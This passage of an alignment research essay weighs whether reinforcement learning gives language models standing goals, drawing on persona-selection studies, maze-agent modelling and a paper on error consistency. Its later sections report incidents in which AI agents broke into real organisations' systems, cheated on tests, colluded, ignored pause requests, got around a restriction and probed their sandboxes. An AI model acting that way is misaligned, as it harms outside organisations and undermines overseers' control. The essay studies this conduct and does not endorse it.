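Hubinger and colleagues call the first alternative the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*, after reinforcement learning from human feedback. If it is true, the model still predicts text, and developers can look for a safe condition for its predictions and choose rewards that lead to that condition. If the training produces an agent instead, changing the condition only changes the circumstances in which the agent pursues its objective.

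Hubinger and colleagues suggest setting the condition without reinforcement learning if mixing in pretraining and adding a KL penalty don't keep a model predictive. One example is a *soft prompt*, a list of numbers that takes the place of words at the start of the text. Developers train these numbers without changing the model's weights.

Soft prompts also make it possible to test whether some prompt gets the base model to do everything the fine-tuned model does. If one does, fine-tuning has probably only conditioned the predictor. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence, because such a prompt might still exist. Another test is to see how easily a little extra training restores the model's original predictions. Quick recovery would show that the predictor survived fine-tuning, although a repointed planner could exist alongside it.

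Researchers could also vary the reward. If models trained on a helpfulness reward, its reverse and random rewards all act more like agents than they did before, the cause is probably reinforcement learning itself rather than what was rewarded.

Another proposal is to look for signs of agency directly, by asking a model what it would do if people wanted to shut it down, or what goal it would give an AI it was building. A predictor will show some of these signs whenever it simulates a person, so its answers should be compared with people's answers. A model that seems much more agentic than people is probably not just predicting an ordinary person, though it could be predicting an unusually driven one. Stated wishes are weak evidence, since a good predictor will write "I want money" wherever a character would say it. It would be stronger evidence if a model predicted less accurately than it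 could and its errors all pushed events toward the same outcome.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that comes close to this. Researchers there gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user asks for either a simple probability exercise or a seriously harmful task, depending on a coin toss. The message stopped just before the result of the toss, and the model had to continue it. A good predictor should give heads and tails about the same chance. Claude continued with the result that led to the exercise 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. The same tendency appeared across 50 versions of the message, while the base model typically gave each result a probability of around 50%.

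The assistant's preferences affected what the model wrote even though it was continuing the user's words, not speaking as the assistant. This counts against the strict view that fine-tuning only conditions a predictor. A defender could say that the model now predicts a world in which events go the way the assistant prefers, but the view rules out very little if it allows conditions that strange.

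### One character in charge

Marks and colleagues think that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They call this idea the *persona selection model*, though they don't claim it is original. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of person would respond that way, since training on the example should make the Assistant more like that person.

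The rule accounts for emergent misalignment, since someone who secretly writes insecure code is more likely to have other bad intentions. It also explains a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training contained no examples of it doing so. The model had learned a fact about a character and used it when playing that character.

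The rule also helps in judging reports of hidden goals. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips and planned how to hide it. The researchers find it extremely implausible that any of Claude's later training encouraged that goal. Paperclips are the standard example in writing about dangerous AI, so the model was probably giving the secret that an AI in a story would have. A sinister goal in a model's reasoning is therefore not enough to show that reward gave the model a target.

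If the Assistant accounts for everything the system does, developers only need to get one character right. Marks and colleagues aren't sure it does, and they compare several possibilities.

- In the view furthest from their own model, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. People often illustrate this with a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask.
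- In the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims.
- In between, training might add a simple mechanism that chooses which character to run. Suppose that developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a liar. Or it could switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. No character would then be lying, but the system would still deceive the user.
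- Another character may be playing the Assistant, as an actor might, and may distort the part to suit its own aims.

A repointed search would be closest to the shoggoth, because the planner's target wouldn't belong to any character. Marks and colleagues report some evidence against a strong version of this view. Outside the usual conversation format, Claude writes much like a base model. Claude Opus 4.6 continued a plain request for a poem about cats as part of a data file when the request came without that format. An agent with its own aims would presumably have them in both settings, though it might have no use for them while completing a data file. The coin toss is one of the rarer cases where something does carry over. Marks and colleagues suggest the Assistant's traits could be leaking into other text, but the shoggoth view also explains it.

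They offer two reasons to expect the character to account for most of a model's agency. First, later training may mostly bring out what the base model could already do. Second, simulating characters is already a flexible way to pursue goals, and developers mostly reward things that a helpful, knowledgeable person could do, so refining a character is an easy way to earn the reward. This is the same reasoning as in premise 3, except that training reuses a character instead of a bare planner.

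Both reasons could weaken. More reinforcement learning gives a model more chances to learn something that no character had. Some future tasks, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings, may also suit no human character. Marks and colleagues did not find that their account became less reliable during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up later training, but they think it could in the future.

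The best evidence for a dominant character would be side effects that fit a human personality. If a model rewarded for blunt answers also became less patient in tasks where impatience wasn't rewarded, a dominant character would explain the change better than a search redirected toward a target. Evidence for a redirected search would be an aim that few people in the training text have and that stayed the same whichever character the model was playing.

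### A bundle of rewarded habits

Reward could mostly shape habits, even in a model that can plan. A travel assistant might learn to check a second airline, mention the baggage allowance and keep trying after an error, without any of these habits depending on a representation of what the customer or the rater wants.

Habits should fail in recognisable ways. For example, the assistant might check a second airline on a route that only one airline flies, or keep retrying after the customer has cancelled the trip. Changing the reward for one habit should also leave most of the others unchanged, whereas a planner whose target changed would at once adjust everything that served the old target.

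Choices can look consistent without a single target behind them. To explain the fairly consistent preferences of their maze agents, Brown and Young built a small mathematical model in which an agent has a value for each colour and each shape, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on a new goal object raises the values of its features until the object's total reaches a fixed level. If all features are equally easy to learn, each of the object's two features gains

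(*V* − current total) / 2,

where *V* is the fixed level.

Suppose *V* is 4 and all the values start at zero. Training on red crosses gives red a value of 2 and crosses a value of 2. If the agent then trains on black crosses, a black cross already totals 2, so black and crosses each need to gain only 1. Black ends at 1, crosses end at 3 and red stays at 2. The black cross now totals 4, as training required, but the red cross totals 5, so the agent would prefer its old goal to its new one. It would go to the red cross first about 73% of the time under Brown and Young's formula for choices.

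The numbers in this example are invented, and the full model also allows for features that the agents learn faster or confuse with one another. Shapes generally mattered more than colours. With 57 fitted parameters shared across 298 agents, the model predicted preferences better than the simpler versions that Brown and Young tried. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. A version that ignored the order of the stages predicted nearly as well, so order explained only a small part of the differences between agents.

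For premise 5, the example shows what an evaluation can miss. A developer who tested the agent only on mazes with a black cross would conclude that the second stage had worked, because the old attraction appears only when both objects are present. These were small image-processing networks with one training run for each sequence of goals, so the exact formula probably doesn't carry over to language models. But the formula doesn't require a planner, and it still produces preferences consistent enough to look like the pursuit of a goal.

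### The same harm from different causes

None of the alternatives is inherently safe. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. For example, they suggest that a character who believes its developer has mistreated it might sabotage the developer's work. If a character had the same ambition in every conversation and planned as well as the best human strategists, it would be about as dangerous as a repointed search with that ambition. A predictor could also do great harm by accurately predicting what a dangerous agent would do next.

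The difference is more in what would predict the harm and what would correct it. Suppose again that getting the last seat on a flight requires a false statement, and the trained model makes it.

| What training produced | Why the model makes the statement | Where it would probably mislead people again | What might correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned predictor | The text reads like the record of an assistant who lies for customers | Wherever the text suggests the same kind of assistant | A different condition, such as a prompt that describes an honest assistant |
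| Dominant character | The character puts loyalty to customers above the rules | In many tasks, wherever loyalty conflicts with honesty | Training that makes the character more honest |
| Bundle of heuristics | Reward strengthened a habit of entering whatever the form accepts | On similar forms | Penalties for that habit, and separate ones for other bad habits |
| Repointed search | The statement gets the seat | Wherever misleading someone helps to reach the target | A change of target, since penalties may only teach the model to avoid getting caught |

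The last row explains why repointing is a special concern. If developers reward honesty, an honest character should become more honest in general, while a planner that aims at bookings might learn only which lies the raters detect. But a deceptive character could learn the same thing, so the rows are less distinct in practice than in the table.

### Do models fail in a consistent direction?

An agent that competently pursues the wrong target should keep making mistakes that serve that target. A travel assistant that aimed to earn commissions, for example, would keep recommending the same overpriced fares. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent models' mistakes are in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They usually ran a model at least 30 times on each question and split its error into two parts. *Bias* is the error in the model's average answer, and *variance* is how much its answers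 scatter around that average. Their main measure, variance as a share of total error, is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

Suppose a question has four possible answers and error is measured as squared error, which counts 2 for each wrong choice. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has an error of 2, all of it bias. Another model is right 70% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong answers. Its error is 0.6, made up of 0.12 bias and 0.48 variance, so it scores 0.8 on the measure.

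Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, software repairs and questions about risky AI behaviour. Mistakes became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions also take longer, the researchers compared the shorter half of the attempts at each question with the longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their mistakes were noticeably less consistent.

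The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made more consistent mistakes on easy questions and slightly less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

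If that held for language models, it would weaken the argument about redirected search, in which planning skill comes first and the target can be wrong. But every training example in this experiment contained the correct objective, so the networks had no opportunity to learn a different one that scored equally well. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by the forum user RobertM, adds that the smaller networks' bias came from a lack of ability rather than from aiming at something else.

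RobertM complains more broadly that the measure has little to do with what people normally mean by coherence. It counts a broken model that gives the same answer to every question as perfectly coherent, and it can count a model that almost never errs as highly incoherent, because it describes only the model's few errors. One of the researchers agreed in the comments that the word had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. Sohl-Dickstein, another of the researchers, said they had revised their blog post to clarify that the measure is separate from how much error a model makes.

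The measure can also miss a hidden aim. Suppose a travel assistant gives the right answer 99% of the time and, at random, recommends the fare with the highest commission the other 1%. In squared error, 99% of its error is variance, even though every mistake serves the same aim. A commenter on RobertM's post raised the related problem that acting at random is sometimes the best strategy. For example, a poker player who bluffs unpredictably may want only to win.

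The result about longer reasoning has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

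Another commenter defended the study's relevance. If training builds a strong general planner with the wrong target, the planner should be able to identify the action that best serves that target, and it will usually take that action. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against such a planner. The reasoning seems sound, but in most of the tasks a wrong target would have had little effect on the model's behavior. A model whose goal is to please raters and a model whose goal is to help will both guess at a chemistry question they can't answer. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a clearly correct answer, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals.

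The study also reports a survey in which one group ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that the six people who ranked coherence disagreed wildly. The post also argues that a superintelligent system with several distinct personalities could still cause a catastrophe. If so, a failure of premise 5 would not guarantee safety.

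### Motive in the 2026 incidents

Newer agents than those in that study can work on a single task for more than a day. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

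Anthropic's first report, in July, had accepted what the models wrote in their reasoning, that the systems were part of a simulation. The September assessment withdrew that explanation. It found that the models had tended to dismiss good evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly. But they kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, except when they tried to end the task altogether. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide what the models had done.

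In the most serious case, researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 at points partway through the run and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model admitted more often that it might cause harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

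These results suggest that the assigned task had too much influence over the models. An agent with a separate aim could have used the access to pursue it, for example by gathering resources unrelated to the exercise, but none of the models did. This is what we would expect if the aim came from the prompt, though it isn't conclusive, because a patient agent might have waited for a better opportunity.

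The habit of calling things simulated may be a learned rule of thumb. Many of Anthropic's training tasks are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the website or program wasn't real. Anthropic thinks that such training may incline models to assume a simulation whenever they are uncertain, a habit that would work in training and fail outside it. But the behaviour became less common as training went on, so reward doesn't seem to have strengthened it steadily, and Anthropic did not find a definite cause.

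OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a larger incident. Agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests found ways to communicate, then broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two of the main causes were that the agents were looking for ways to cheat on their tests and that they rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

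Most of the agents had already worked out the answer to their task from public material. They kept going, in many cases for days, because they had read that the test's scoring also checked whether a solution used the intended method. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the extra work gained them nothing.

This is the best evidence for premise 4 in these reports. When satisfying the scoring program became different from finding the answer, the agents tried to satisfy the program as they understood it. That target concerns the world outside the text. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced a related kind of cheating, in which agents probed the systems around their task, and that this cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the model.

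The same incident is less favourable to premise 5. Some agents drifted from their own tasks and collected access and information that might be useful to the group. One noted in its reasoning that it had "diverged" from its original exercise. Agents also adopted goals from other agents' messages without consistently questioning them. A model with a firm aim of its own should be harder to divert. Most of the agents were copies of one model, and a shared aim could also have led them to cooperate, but they got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. OpenAI traces the communication to earlier training in which it taught agents to work together.

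*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that had two conflicting sets of instructions. OpenAI had told it to report its results only inside the company, but the public contest it was working on asked for public submissions. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent an hour getting around a restriction to do so, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that the model stayed aligned for longer when it was trained to remember them better. If a hidden aim had been driving the model, a better memory for the user's instructions wouldn't have been an obvious remedy.

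### A goal in the prompt or a goal in the weights

Current agents competently pursue goals given in the prompt, sometimes far past the point where a sensible person would stop. According to the argument about redirected search, reinforcement learning would instead produce a standing goal in the weights that the model brings to every task. A route planner that sends a driver through closed roads to reach Seattle is dangerous, but the driver still chose the destination. The planner would have a standing goal if it steered every trip toward Seattle, whatever the driver entered.

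Reinforcement learning on many different tasks rewards a model for continuing to take its goals from the prompt. If one task is to debug a program and the next is to book a flight, a model whose fixed aim is debugging will fail at the second. A fixed aim could survive this training only if it led the model to do well at every task. Gaining power later would be one such aim. A simpler one is scoring well with whatever checks the work, and this fits how the agents in the Hugging Face incident behaved.

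A tendency to satisfy the checker can carry over to new situations. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident and ran nine models in it. Eight never carried out the attack. The ninth, a version of Claude Opus that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored, attacked in 38% of runs. Training had taught this model something more general than a trick for one task. But it attacked to complete the task it had been given, and in most runs it didn't attack. A strong habit of cheating, or a character who cheats, would explain this as well as a standing goal would.

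The recklessness also appears outside security exercises in which the model plays an intruder. In ordinary software and data tasks, Mythos 5 tested the limits of its isolated environment in about 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, almost never did. Anthropic suspects that most of the gap comes from differences in how much the models had learned to exploit flawed scoring, though it hasn't confirmed this. If a standing goal caused the behaviour in Mythos 5, changes in training could remove that goal, or at least the successor no longer acted on it in these tests.

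A more direct test would give a model many unrelated tasks and the same opportunity in each, such as unguarded access to extra computing power. A model that takes its goals from the prompt should use the access when it helps with the task, as it might when training a program, and ignore it when writing a poem. If the model kept taking the computing power while writing poems, whatever character the prompt called for, the natural explanation would be a goal that persists across tasks. A model that never took it might have no such goal, or might have recognised that it was being tested.
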